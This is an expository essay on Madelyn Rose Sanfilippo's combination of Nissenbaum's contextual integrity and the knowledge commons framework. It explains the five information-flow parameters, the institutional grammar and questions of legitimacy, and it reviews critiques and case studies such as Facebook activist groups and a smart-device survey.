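# Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo's synthesis of contextual integrity and the knowledge commons framework

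## Contextual integrity, knowledge commons and the grammar of rules

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo is an information scientist who studies how people govern technology and the data it produces. She and several co-authors have combined two frameworks that developed separately. Contextual integrity (CI) is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework is a set of research questions about how communities manage the knowledge they share. Researchers can use the combined framework, GKC-CI, to describe how personal information moves and who made the rules for its movement.

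Sanfilippo is an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to *Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo*, her staff profile at the university's School of Information Sciences, she took her doctorate at Indiana University and is an affiliate of its Ostrom Workshop, a research centre that the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded there in 1973. The joint work first appeared in *Privacy as Commons* (Frischmann, Sanfilippo and Strandburg, 2018), which set out the theory and used it to re-examine older case studies. Her co-authors, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg, are both law professors. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg (2021) then edited *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*, a book of new cases with the article reprinted as its first chapter. *GKC-CI* (Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe, 2022) presented the combination as "a unifying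 framework".

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum developed CI to explain what people felt they were losing as databases, networks and cameras spread. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. She chose "flow" because it is a neutral word for any passage of information between parties, whereas "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. On this definition, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy. People who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience usually have secrecy in mind, and on that view every useful transfer of information reduces privacy.

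A flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care or education. A context consists of roles, activities and, above all, purposes, so it is more than a place. Its norms may be written or unwritten, strict or loose, and may come from a legislature or from habit. For example, people can feel angry when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage, even if no law forbids it.

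To state such a norm in full, one has to fill in five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it is about;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information may pass, such as consent or confidentiality.

Changing one parameter, such as the recipient, can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) describes someone who is content to share data from a Fitbit, a wearable fitness tracker, with a doctor, but who would see it as a violation if the same data about them went to an insurance company.

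The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, but it is important. Consent is the best-known example, though the person who consents need not be the subject. Nissenbaum cites a rule under the US health-privacy law HIPAA that lets a provider show psychotherapy notes to the patient, who is both subject and recipient, only with the psychiatrist's approval. Reciprocity is another transmission principle. Nissenbaum argues that passers-by can normally see who is looking at them and that street cameras take this away, in reply to defenders of the cameras who say that anyone in public is visible anyway.

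She insists on all five because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. In two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, respondents were sensitive to every parameter, and different people could read an incomplete description in different ways. Whether five are enough is less settled. Anupam Datta, a collaborator who helped to formalise the theory, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. One reason to add it is that a company that is not allowed to buy certain data can buy the company that holds them.

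### Nissenbaum's three-step test

A theory that condemned every departure from existing norms would condemn most new technology, including the useful kind. Nissenbaum therefore treats a breach as the start of an inquiry. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg (2021), in *Privacy and Knowledge Commons*, summarise her procedure in three steps:

1. Identify the entrenched norm of the context and check whether the new practice breaks it. If it does, the practice violates contextual integrity on its face.
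2. Consider what the practice does to moral and political values such as autonomy and freedom.
3. Consider whether the practice fits the purposes and values of the context. If it does, the old norm may be the thing that ought to change, and the presumption against the practice can fall.

In her 2019 article Nissenbaum also has the evaluator weigh the interests of the affected parties, that is, who gains and who loses.

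Medical confidentiality illustrates the third step, which is the distinctive one. Suppose a clinic breaks an old norm by passing diagnoses to prospective employers. Nissenbaum judges the practice by what health care is for, rather than by weighing the patient's interest in a job against the employer's interest in healthy staff. Patients who fear such disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's, so the flow defeats the purpose of the context. Now suppose the clinic reports an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. The same step can favour this disclosure, because preventing contagion is among the aims of health care.

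Some practices are not covered by any existing norm. In *Privacy in Context*, an online guide that shares its title with Nissenbaum's 2010 book, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this a lacuna and evaluate it the same way as a breach. Only a flow that conforms to existing norms is exempt from further scrutiny.

Nissenbaum gives entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they embody a settled compromise among many interests. An obvious objection to that exemption is that norms often become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and she concedes that this may be so. She replies, with more hope than argument, that a clear-eyed evaluation should expose the tyranny of convention at least as well as any other method would. We learn little from this reply about who made a given norm or who had no say in it. Commons researchers have studied such questions for decades,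 though mostly in relation to fish, forests and water.

### From fisheries to shared knowledge

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource overuse it until it fails. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities of fishers, herders and irrigators often avoided this outcome by making their own rules, and she won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. She and her colleagues built the Institutional Analysis and Development framework to compare such cases. It sorts what a researcher should examine into a standard set of categories.

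Michael Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg adapted that framework to knowledge in two law-journal articles of 2009 and 2010. The current name comes from their 2014 book, *Governing Knowledge Commons*. In *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, Madison (2024) gives three reasons why they could not simply borrow Ostrom's version. First, people have to produce knowledge, whereas fish exist whether or not anyone governs them. Second, one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, so overuse is not the obvious first concern. Third, Ostrom's framework centres on individuals who make rational decisions, while Madison and his colleagues wanted room for history, culture and group identity. He points out that the Wikipedia community is itself one of the main things that community produces.

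"Commons" here means that members of a community share a resource under their own institutions, which restrict sharing as well as permit it. Madison writes that material in a knowledge commons "is not simply fully free and open". Restrictions can even lead people to share more. *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons* includes a study of meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. People speak more freely because others are not allowed to name them outside the meeting. *Privacy and Knowledge Commons* argues more generally that if personal information could go anywhere, people would either keep it to themselves or risk unfair harm when it spread, and that a trusted arrangement for managing it gives them a reason to share.

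### How the parts of the framework fit together

The unit of analysis is the action arena, a recurring type of situation in which members of a community interact over a resource or its governance. The characteristics of the resource, the attributes of the community and the rules-in-use are the inputs that shape these interactions. The interactions settle into patterns, whose outcomes alter all three inputs for later interactions.

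Madison's study of Galaxy Zoo illustrates the loop. In this project, thousands of volunteers classify galaxies from a large astronomical survey. The resource began as a mass of unclassified data that a doctoral student at Oxford could not get through alone. The community consisted of a few professional leaders and a crowd of amateurs. The rules set few requirements for joining, and sanctions for misbehaviour were slight or absent. Repeated classification improved the resource and also changed the community. Active volunteers came to see themselves as amateur scientists, contributed new knowledge and took some part in running the project.

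The analyst has to choose an arena narrow enough that its inputs can be stated precisely ("medicine" is too broad) but broad enough to show a pattern. A committee that decides who may become a member, or what the rules will be, is also an action arena, so the same method applies to making rules and to living under them. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, reports that Ostrom later recommended dropping the distinction between an "action arena" and an "action situation", but the GKC literature has kept the older term, "action arena".

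Rules-in-use are the rules people actually follow, while rules-on-the-books are those written in laws and policies. The two may coincide. But if a hospital's policy forbids staff to discuss patients in the lift, and they do it daily without anyone objecting, the rule-in-use allows it. A researcher who read only the policy would miss this. A group may also enforce a custom that nobody has written down.

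The framework is a long list of questions, grouped by topic, from the legal and cultural background to the costs and benefits of what the community does. One is "Are there impacted groups that have no say in governance?" Madison says the framework is neither a theory nor a recommendation that people set up more commons. A researcher who works through the list learns how an arrangement operates and whom it affects, but the list provides no standard for judging whether the arrangement is good. Most GKC studies have judged communities by the communities' own goals.

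### Strategies, norms and rules

"Rules-in-use" is a loose term, because it takes in habits and expectations along with rules in the strict sense. For a finer sorting, Sanfilippo and her co-authors use a scheme known as the institutional grammar, which Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, published in 1995. Ostrom (2005) revised it with Sue Crawford for the book *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. The grammar breaks an institutional statement, meaning any shared understanding about what people do or should do, into as many as five components:

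- Attributes say to whom the statement applies. If it names no one in particular, it covers every member of the group.
- The deontic is a modal word: "may", "must" or "must not".
- The aim is the action or outcome in question. It has to be something people can both do and refrain from doing.
- Conditions say when and where the statement holds. The default is always and everywhere.
- The "or else" is the sanction that the institution assigns for non-compliance.

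A strategy has attributes, an aim and conditions. A norm has these and a deontic. A rule has all five. Ostrom's own examples are homely:

| Component | Strategy | Norm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The person who placed a phone call | Users of the shared microwave | All villagers |
| Deontic | None | Must | Must not |
| Aim | Call back | Clean up their own mess | Let their animals trample the irrigation channels |
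| Conditions | When the call gets disconnected | Always (default) | Always (default) |
| Or else | None | None | The owner of the livestock pays a fine |

These definitions are narrower than ordinary speech, and narrower than Nissenbaum's "norm", which can include a law with penalties attached.

The "or else" causes the most trouble in practice. The words alone do not create one. Ostrom requires that the group decided on the consequence collectively, that another rule or norm authorises or obliges someone to impose it, and that someone has the task of watching for breaches. A village or a club can meet all three requirements without a government. McGinnis explains that dirty looks over a soup-stained microwave do not count because nobody holds a position responsible for giving them.

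The distinctions matter because each type of statement affects behaviour through a different mechanism. Ostrom illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets *c*. If neither does, each gets *d*. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 1, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. If *c* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once each get 0.2.

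A strategy changes only what the players expect of each other. Suppose both plan to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The plan holds if *c* + *tc* > 1 + *td*, where *t* is the number of further rounds they expect. With the values above, *t* has to be greater than 1. A norm changes the payoffs, because people feel pride when they keep it and guilt or shame when they break it. Against a cooperative partner, cooperation becomes the better choice once those feelings are together worth more than 1 − *c*, which is 0.4. A rule adds a fine. The feelings and the fine together have to exceed 0.4, so even a player without those feelings may comply, provided the monitor and the enforcer both do their jobs.

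Sorting norms from rules is harder outside a game. In *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, Watkins and Westphal (2015) applied the grammar to ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, drawing on 80 interviews and more than 50 meetings and workdays they sat in on. They first planned to tag rules and norms sentence by sentence in software, but this failed because people explained how things get done through anecdotes and opinions. The researchers had to reconstruct the statements by hand, and on a first batch they agreed about 80 percent of the time. They also describe an earlier study in which Xavier Basurto and colleagues coded two pieces of US legislation and found mostly norms, because they counted a sanction only where the text stated it explicitly. Whether a statement counts as a norm or a rule can therefore depend on how far the analyst looks for a penalty. In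 the Chicago groups, norms were common and especially important in guiding what people did, and much of the evidence for them came from conversation and observation.

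## The argument that communities decide which information flows are appropriate

Nissenbaum's usual examples are settings like a hospital, where patients meet norms that other people settled long ago. Ostrom's are closer to a group of volunteers restoring woodland, who make many of their own norms. This difference helps explain why their followers ask different questions about norms. A CI researcher asks whether a norm serves its context. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg also ask who made it and whether those people had the standing to make it. They do not think a community's approval is enough to make a flow appropriate, though the phrase "privacy as commons" can give that impression.

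### Norms and the purposes they serve

In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum says that information flows preserve privacy when they conform to *legitimate* norms. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a defence of CI, counts a norm as legitimate insofar as it supports the ends, purposes and values of its context, and illegitimate insofar as it undermines them. Nissenbaum regrets not stressing these purposes enough in her earlier work.

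On this view, the origin of a norm matters little. Medical confidentiality, for example, would serve health care just as well no matter who had invented it.

CI's indifference to where norms come from also protects people who are in no position to bargain. Nissenbaum contrasts CI with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies. Under notice and choice, a company respects privacy as long as it tells people what it does and lets them refuse, whatever it does with the data. She calls such approaches procedural and holds that substantive dos and don'ts define an appropriate flow, though she does not rule out procedural requirements as well. For example, a client does not have to negotiate for a lawyer's confidentiality. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* adds that the duties of familiar roles such as lawyer and teacher come from outside any particular exchange, and that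 regulators could hold companies to similar duties.

The weak point is that people disagree about purposes. Nissenbaum herself acknowledges that some think health care should put prevention before cure, and that some think doctors should steer their patients rather than follow their wishes. People who disagree about what health care is for will probably disagree about which information flows serve it, and someone then has to decide which flows are appropriate.

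### Who made the norm

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg start from this gap. In *Privacy and Knowledge Commons* they say that Nissenbaum treats contextual norms as "largely exogenous", meaning that she takes them as given. A researcher can apply her test without finding out who wrote a norm, who objected to it or whether anyone follows it.

They trace the difference to the role people have in each framework. In CI, people are individuals in a broad domain such as education, while in GKC they are members of a community that manages some resource, so it is natural to ask how the members run it. They do not treat the contrast as absolute, since one could study all teachers as a community or apply CI to a local club.

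The charge is somewhat too broad, because CI has room for questions about where norms come from, though it offers no method for answering them. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), which adopts CI, lists places where people pick up norms, including families, schooling, the arts and the reactions of others, but this only explains how a person learns a norm that already exists. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider come closer when they tell the evaluator to consider how a practice shifts power among the people it affects, although this does not cover the power that shaped the old norm. *Position* (2025) concedes that governing institutions can reflect norms suited to a context's values but do not always do so.

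GKC supplies a method that accounts for influences from outside the community. Sanfilippo and her co-authors hold that a community and its wider environment jointly determine the rules-in-use. They mention parents who trade advice about local health services on Baby Center, a parenting website. The parents set some of the terms, and others come from the site's design and from laws on health and children. A researcher who looked only at what the parents had agreed would miss most of the constraints on what they can post. In their *Introduction* to the 2021 book, the same authors call privacy a collective action problem because people negotiate norms of appropriate flow with each other and often contest them.

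### Fitting the grammar to the five parameters

To study rules for information flows, the combined framework has to connect CI's five parameters with the institutional grammar. In *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe do this by taking the more detailed categories from each. The grammar puts everyone and everything involved under "attributes", which CI divides into sender, recipient, subject and information type. CI puts every constraint under "transmission principle", which the grammar divides into aim, condition, modality and consequence. The combined framework therefore has eight parameters instead of CI's five.

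Their example is a voice assistant that uses recordings of people to personalise advertisements. They do not name a recipient, so the version below adds one.

| CI parameter | Component of the grammar | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Attributes | The assistant |
| Subject | Attributes | Its user |
| Information type | Attributes | Audio recordings |
| Recipient | Attributes | An advertising company (added) |
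| Transmission principle | Aim | To personalise advertisements |
| Transmission principle | Condition | When the user does not pay for an ad-free subscription |
| Transmission principle | Modality | "May" |
| Transmission principle | Consequence | Loss of the service |

The statement is a strategy without the last two rows: the assistant sends recordings of its user to an advertising company to personalise advertisements when the user has no ad-free subscription. It becomes a norm if we add that the assistant "may" send them, and a rule if we also add that a user who refuses loses the service.

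The missing recipient matters by CI's standard because the recordings might stay with the manufacturer or go to a company the user has never heard of. When the same authors later surveyed people about smart devices, they specified the recipient as either the manufacturer or a third party.

The schemes match less closely than they appear to in the table. In Ostrom's grammar the aim is an action or outcome, such as calling someone back, but in the synthesis it is closer to a purpose. The change is useful because it lets the framework account for how the recipient uses the information, which is what Datta urged Nissenbaum to add.

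The other changes are more awkward. *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations* (2023) counts hedging as a kind of modality, alongside words that put pressure on someone to act. But a company that writes "we may share your recordings" is usually leaving itself free to share them or not, and the sentence obliges nobody to do anything. The same paper counts penalties for withholding consent, and even benefits for going ahead, as consequences. In the voice-assistant rule, the penalty falls on the user who refuses, whereas Ostrom's "or else" falls on whoever breaks the rule and counts only if the group decided on it collectively. A manufacturer that cuts off the service has usually consulted no one, so a reader who took "rule" in Ostrom's sense would wrongly assume that its terms had collective backing.

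### Three questions about legitimacy

Sorting a statement with the grammar does not show whether anyone had the right to make it. For that, Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg turn to procedural legitimacy, the acceptability that a rule gets from how, and by whom, it was made. They expect it to matter especially for privacy, because rules about personal information often neglect the people whom the information describes, who may not even belong to the community. *Privacy and Knowledge Commons* poses three questions, which the voice assistant can illustrate:

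- Do the different kinds of members regard the procedures behind the rules as legitimate? Most earlier GKC studies asked only this. The assistant's owners can accept the terms or leave the device in its box, but they had no part in writing the terms.
- Do the rules take adequate account of outsiders whom they affect? A dinner guest whose voice the device records has accepted nothing.
- Do the outside rules that bind the community respond adequately to its members' interests? Consumer law might, for example, treat a click on "I agree" as full consent.

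A self-governing community is most likely to fail the question about outsiders. Sanfilippo, Strandburg and Frischmann warn in *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*, the conclusion of the 2021 book, that giving members a voice does not guarantee that anyone will attend to non-members. They also separate consent from participation. A patient who signs a research form agrees to a use of the data but gets no say in the rules under which researchers later share it. On this point they cite *Social Media Is Not a Context* (2020), which Nissenbaum and Sanfilippo wrote with Strandburg, Ashley Gorham and Mark Verstraete. Nissenbaum and Sanfilippo also co-wrote *Legitimacy in Context* (2019) with others, so the two camps are less separate than a summary of their arguments suggests.

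"Legitimate" has several meanings here. Langvatn (2025), in *What Is It We Disagree about When We Disagree about the Legitimacy of an Institution?*, argues that the concept changes so much largely because the institutional quality it refers to is internally complex and varies with the setting. Nissenbaum calls a norm legitimate if it serves its context. Sanfilippo and her co-authors sometimes mean that suitable people made it in a suitable way, and sometimes that people *perceive* it as acceptable, which is the sense used in many of the GKC list's questions. Perceived legitimacy can change without the other two kinds changing. For example, a manufacturer could raise the perceived legitimacy of its terms with a good advertising campaign, without changing the terms or letting anyone else help to write them.

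### Whether a fair process can produce a bad norm

Suppose the tenants of a block of flats hold an open debate that every household attends, then vote to post on a noticeboard the names of anyone behind with the rent. The process is hard to fault, but tenants who fear being named may borrow at ruinous rates or hide their difficulties until it is too late for anyone to help. If the tenants' association exists to keep people securely housed, the new norm works against that purpose, which would count against it under Nissenbaum's test.

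Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg can accept that verdict because they keep the substantive test of whether a rule suits its context, and add a procedural test of whether the process behind the rule justifies its sometimes unequal effects. *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance* goes further and argues that a commons can be illegitimate and socially harmful even when it succeeds in building the resource its members wanted. It adds that society sometimes does best to stop people from pooling information at all, and gives white supremacists and terrorists as examples. If such a group chose its targets by a fair majority vote, the list would still be unacceptable.

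The reverse case is harder for them. Suppose doctors alone devised the norm of medical confidentiality and never asked a patient. If a fair process were necessary, the norm would lose its legitimacy, and patients would be worse off. It seems more sensible to treat a poor process as a reason to check whom the rule disadvantages. The authors do not say which of the two tests takes priority when they conflict.

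A more demanding idea of procedure would reduce the conflict. They cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for an account of legitimacy as consensus, reached through decision-making that includes everyone potentially affected. A household in arrears could then block the noticeboard by refusing to agree. But hardly any real rule would pass this test, and even most good rules would fail. In their 2022 article on GKC-CI, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues say that privacy technology should meet people's expectations and, separately, that the conception of privacy behind it should be ethically defensible. This is more workable, although they don't explain what "ethically defensible" means.

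### Whether describing governance can settle a dispute over values

Many hard cases involve two contexts at once. For example, a school nurse might learn that a pupil has an eating disorder. The norms of health care favour confidentiality, but the norms of schooling may favour telling a teacher or parent. Nissenbaum wrote in her 2010 book that she could think of no way to handle conflicts between contexts except case by case. Diamantis (2025) quotes this remark against her in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*.

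*Privacy and Knowledge Commons* offers governance as perhaps "the only practical way forward" in such cases. This is reasonable, since people who will never agree on whether health or schooling comes first may still accept the decision of a body they trust. But they have to set up that body, and their disagreement is likely to return when they do. Someone who thinks health care is about the patient's autonomy will want the pupil to have the largest say, while someone who thinks a school stands in for the parents will want to hear from them first. Neither can defend a choice of procedure without appealing to the disputed values.

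Description can still narrow a dispute, because people often rest value claims on factual ones. If a head teacher defends disclosure by saying that families have always accepted it, a researcher can check that claim. The defence is much weaker if no one ever asked the families, or if pupils have stopped visiting the nurse. Description helps least where the parties agree on the facts but want different things.

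The authors acknowledge this limit, writing that "more is needed to resolve contested normative issues about privacy". They describe the combination with CI, plus the questions about legitimacy, as a step toward resolving them. According to the 2021 conclusion, the value of any commons depends on its overall social impact, but the conclusion gives no method for weighing one person's loss of privacy against another's gain in knowledge.

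### The case against contextual integrity in court

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, focuses more on how judges would apply contextual integrity than on what the theory implies. He argues that if courts adopted it as a legal standard, it would gradually favour companies that want data over the individuals who sue them. He assumes a neutral judge who tries hard to apply the theory correctly, which makes his claim harder to establish.

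His judge would have difficulty weighing values, because Nissenbaum's list of relevant considerations includes freedom, democracy, efficiency and security, and she does not rank them. In 2019 the sociologist James Rule similarly doubted that conscientious analysts with the same facts would all reach the same conclusion. The context is no easier to identify. Nissenbaum has likened a search engine to a public library, where readers expect confidentiality. Google would probably describe its users as customers or as an audience for advertisers, and the advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions.

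Even the library comparison can backfire. Diamantis had to hand over his driving licence to get his son a library card. If Google is like a library, perhaps it is entitled to demand proof of identity before every search. One could answer that libraries check identity because they lend books and want them back. But somebody has to think of that answer and argue it well, and Diamantis expects the companies to have the better lawyers.

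Diamantis's most original argument is that judges' mistakes, even if random, would loosen norms over time. Suppose a company starts a flow that is looser than the existing norm, and someone sues. If the judge wrongly forbids the flow, the company can alter a detail and try again. If the judge wrongly allows it, the individual cannot change the facts to force a new hearing, and people get used to the flow, which makes it the norm for the next case. A patient company can also loosen norms without any judicial mistakes, by changing its practices in steps too small for anyone to notice. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's own admission that contextual integrity seems to have no buffer against such gradual shifts.

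All this is a prediction, and Diamantis cites no court that has used CI in this way. He also says that CI may still be the best theory available. Good lawyers and repeated litigation would help companies under any vague standard, though he argues that CI is vaguer than most. The drift of norms is a problem more specific to CI, and its defenders have a partial reply. Under the test in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, a norm that undermines its context is illegitimate, however familiar it has become. But CI exempts a flow from scrutiny if it conforms to entrenched norms, so an evaluator would never apply this test to a corrupted norm. Defenders could fix this by dropping the exemption, but entrenched norms would then lose much of their privilege.

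Questions about governance would help with drift, because a judge who asked how a norm arose could distinguish a habit that users developed among themselves from one that a company introduced through a series of default settings. The judge could then refuse to treat the company's version as the baseline. This would work only if the judge used the legitimacy questions. Relying on rules-in-use alone would make the problem worse, because they describe what people actually do, which the company has been changing.

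Governance makes the problems of vagueness and cost worse. The judge would have to decide who belongs to the community around a search engine, as well as what kind of context the search engine is. A company could organise a user consultation and submit the minutes as proof of legitimacy. Sanfilippo and her co-authors describe their method as time-consuming and dependent on an active research community, which few plaintiffs could supply. They offer it for research, not as a legal test, and Diamantis's argument is a good reason to keep it that way.

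Diamantis suggests three repairs to CI: describe the context from one party's viewpoint, rank the values, or ban some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places. The commons authors' concern for the people whom information describes supports taking those people's viewpoint, but their framework does not rank the values. A ban looks the most promising in court because it would not change with people's habits. However, Diamantis doubts that a theory with fixed bans would still be recognisable as contextual integrity.

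## What fourteen case studies and a survey of device owners found

Sanfilippo and her co-authors have gathered empirical evidence for the claim that communities help to make their own privacy norms. They reread older studies of knowledge commons, followed political activists on Facebook, and surveyed people who own smart devices.

### Fourteen older cases, read again

Frischmann and colleagues' 2018 article draws on fourteen published case studies that used the GKC framework or Ostrom's original framework. The cases include early aviation clubs, nineteenth-century newspaper editors, the US Congress, and biobanks, which store tissue samples for medical research. The original researchers had mostly asked how people produce knowledge together, but personal information also moved through all of these communities.

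The team used the institutional grammar to sort each community's rules-in-use into strategies, norms and rules. They classified the privacy concerns with a taxonomy that the law professor Daniel Solove published in 2006. It has four headings: collecting information (by surveillance, for example), processing it (such as putting it to a new use), disseminating it (such as breaking a confidence) and invading people's lives or decisions. They found three patterns, which differ in who shapes the rules:

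| Pattern | Cases | Who shapes the rules | Main privacy concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-driven | 2 | Anyone who chooses to take part | Dissemination, with some concern about collection and new uses |
| Member-driven | 10 | A limited membership | New uses and dissemination, with less concern about collection |
| Imposed | 2 | A powerful few, such as funders and lawmakers | New uses and dissemination, with members' concerns about collection sometimes overlooked |

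Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies, is public-driven. The consortium behind it reserves the right to allow some commercial uses of the results, but the volunteers strongly oppose such uses and shun people who break the ban. The rule-in-use is therefore stricter than the formal rule.

The Patient Innovation Project is mostly member-driven. On its website, patients and the relatives or friends who care for them share medical solutions they have devised. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, does not restrict them, because they are free to disclose their own information. The site employs doctors as moderators and limits what people can post. Some groups of patients give up some of the site's protection by passing information to pharmaceutical companies in the hope of faster treatments. For them, this commercial flow is appropriate, although many people would find it alarming.

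Genome commons, which are shared repositories of genetic data, are the clearest case of imposed rules. Publicly funded researchers must contribute their data, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) forbids anyone to identify individuals from the data, and participants who misuse it lose their membership.

### Exclusion and work-arounds

Frischmann and colleagues conclude that people who suffer from rules they had no part in making either challenge the rules openly or work around them. Working around a rule means getting past it without changing it, as the patients did in their dealings with pharmaceutical companies.

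Their cases support this only in part. If exclusion were the main cause, work-arounds should be most common where participants have the least say. But the authors found few in the two imposed cases, which they attribute to strict rules that left little room for informal practices. Some people also work around rules even though they are hardly excluded. Wikipedia contributors sometimes reveal who they are to win an argument, despite a norm of anonymity. Members of Congress, who write the laws, keep their discussions private despite demands for transparency. Work-arounds seem to depend at least as much on how easy a rule is to evade as on who made it, so a lack of work-arounds doesn't show that people accept the rules.

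The evidence is also second-hand, so the team could use only what earlier researchers had noticed, and the GKC question list did not then include a direct question about legitimacy. They acknowledge that their cases lean toward successful commons, so failures of legitimacy are probably under-represented. The two cases with imposed rules, both from biomedical research, are too few to show how such rules usually work. More cases would help, but Uba and Sanfilippo (2025), in *Governing knowledge commons in information science*, find that researchers in the field treat knowledge commons more as a concept than as a theory for analysing evidence.

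Member-driven governance can also leave out the people whom the information describes. In the conclusion to their 2021 book, Sanfilippo and colleagues re-sorted the cases using two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Participants have "voice" if they help make the rules, and "exit" if they can realistically leave. Governance is imposed when they have neither. Sanfilippo and colleagues also found that the people described do not belong to the community in four of the ten member-driven cases, including the biobanks. Doctors and researchers have a voice in the biobanks, but the patients whose tissue and records they share do not.

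Outside pressure can correct this, so rules imposed on a community are not always worse for privacy than rules it makes itself. After complaints that earlier research groups had neglected patients' interests, the NIH made patient representation in governance a condition of funding for a network that studies rare diseases. The researchers could hardly refuse, so patients gained a voice that the earlier groups had not offered them.

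### Activists on a platform they distrusted

In 2018 the authors suggested Facebook communities as a likely example of rules imposed by a company. In *Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism*, Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg (2021) examined 21 such groups from three US movements that protested in early 2017, soon after Donald Trump's election: the Women's March, the March for Science and the Day Without Immigrants, when immigrants stayed off work to show how much the economy depends on them. They analysed almost 495,000 posts, interviewed organisers from all 21 groups and surveyed members.

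The movements used the same platform at about the same time but treated the same kind of information differently. March for Science groups readily exchanged contact details with professional organisations. The New York Women's March would not share its contact list even with close allies. After the march, it invited people to opt in to further emails and then destroyed the original database. Day Without Immigrants groups avoided most outside affiliations to keep participants' names from spreading. An organiser who had worked on both the science and women's marches attributed the difference to trust, saying that respected scientists trust the authorities in a way that people with a history of facing discrimination do not.

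The sign-up figures are harder to interpret. In *Contextual Integrity as Commons Governance in Online Political Organizing*, Sanfilippo and Strandburg compare attendance with sign-ups on Facebook and on Eventbrite, a ticketing site where people could register privately and under a false name.

| Movement | Estimated attendance | Facebook sign-ups | Eventbrite sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March for Science | 206,000 | 61,500 (30%) | 172,000 (83%) |
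| Women's March | 1,578,500 | 402,026 (25%) | 798,800 (51%) |
| Day Without Immigrants | 3,940 | 621 (16%) | 1,278 (32%) |

The researchers think the low figures for the Day Without Immigrants probably reflect fear of leaving a public trail, though they allow for other explanations. If people mainly feared exposure on Facebook, this movement should also show the strongest preference for Eventbrite, but it had 2.1 Eventbrite sign-ups for each one on Facebook, while the March for Science had 2.8. Frightened people may have avoided both sites, but this can't be confirmed from the table. The interviews are better evidence, because organisers described supporters who would not join a group or even keep a Facebook account.

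Day Without Immigrants groups warned people not to mention anyone's immigration status, and moderators deleted posts that did. Of the movement's 4,352 posts, 406 no longer had readable text when the researchers collected them. But the groups could not make Facebook remove every trace of a deleted post. Facebook still made the post's time and identification number available, and replies often stayed up, so a reader could sometimes guess what the post had said.

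Members of all three movements doubted that Facebook should make decisions about their groups' information. Some feared that it would help the immigration authorities. Most stayed because they saw no alternative, and they found ways to reveal less. Organisers used encrypted messaging apps to reach undocumented immigrants, and relatives with secure legal status took the public roles. Some supporters followed a group instead of joining it, which hid their interest from other users. These accounts are stronger evidence than the fourteen cases for a link between exclusion and work-arounds, because the people involved explained their reasons. They also show how little work-arounds can achieve, since these limited what some people exposed but didn't change Facebook's rules.

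Sanfilippo and Strandburg (2019), in *Privacy Governing Knowledge in Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism*, list private decision-making in public groups among their main findings. Many of the smaller groups had between one and 25 people running them, and members often had to infer the rules from what moderators deleted. Survey answers suggest that members generally saw this as legitimate. However, the people with the most to fear were the least likely to join a group, so their views are probably missing from the survey. An apparent community norm may be a decision by a few organisers that the other members were willing to accept.

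### What device owners said they would do

Unlike the activists, someone who buys a smart television usually has no organisers who can make rules for them. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues surveyed owners of these devices to learn what they expected of the information flows and how they would respond to flows they disliked. They recruited 300 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $1 each. After removing 16 unusable responses, they analysed 284.

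The first part presented four scenarios:

- You shop for socks on your phone, and your television shows an advertisement for socks at a nearby shop.
- A neighbour's wife posts about a dream holiday on Facebook, and he then sees an advertisement for a cruise.
- The television's privacy policy says that it may send your information to third parties, and that some features may cost extra if you turn this off.
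- A software engineer you know tells you not to worry, because such tracking is normal and pays for free services.

Seventy-three percent said they would change their behaviour in response to third-party sharing. Over 80 percent would look for a work-around, including 31 percent who would do so even if it took an hour and 32 percent who would do so no matter how difficult it was. Their ideas ranged from deleting cookies to "Sell it and get a plain TV". Fifty-five percent said anonymity alone would not make them change their behaviour or support communication between devices.

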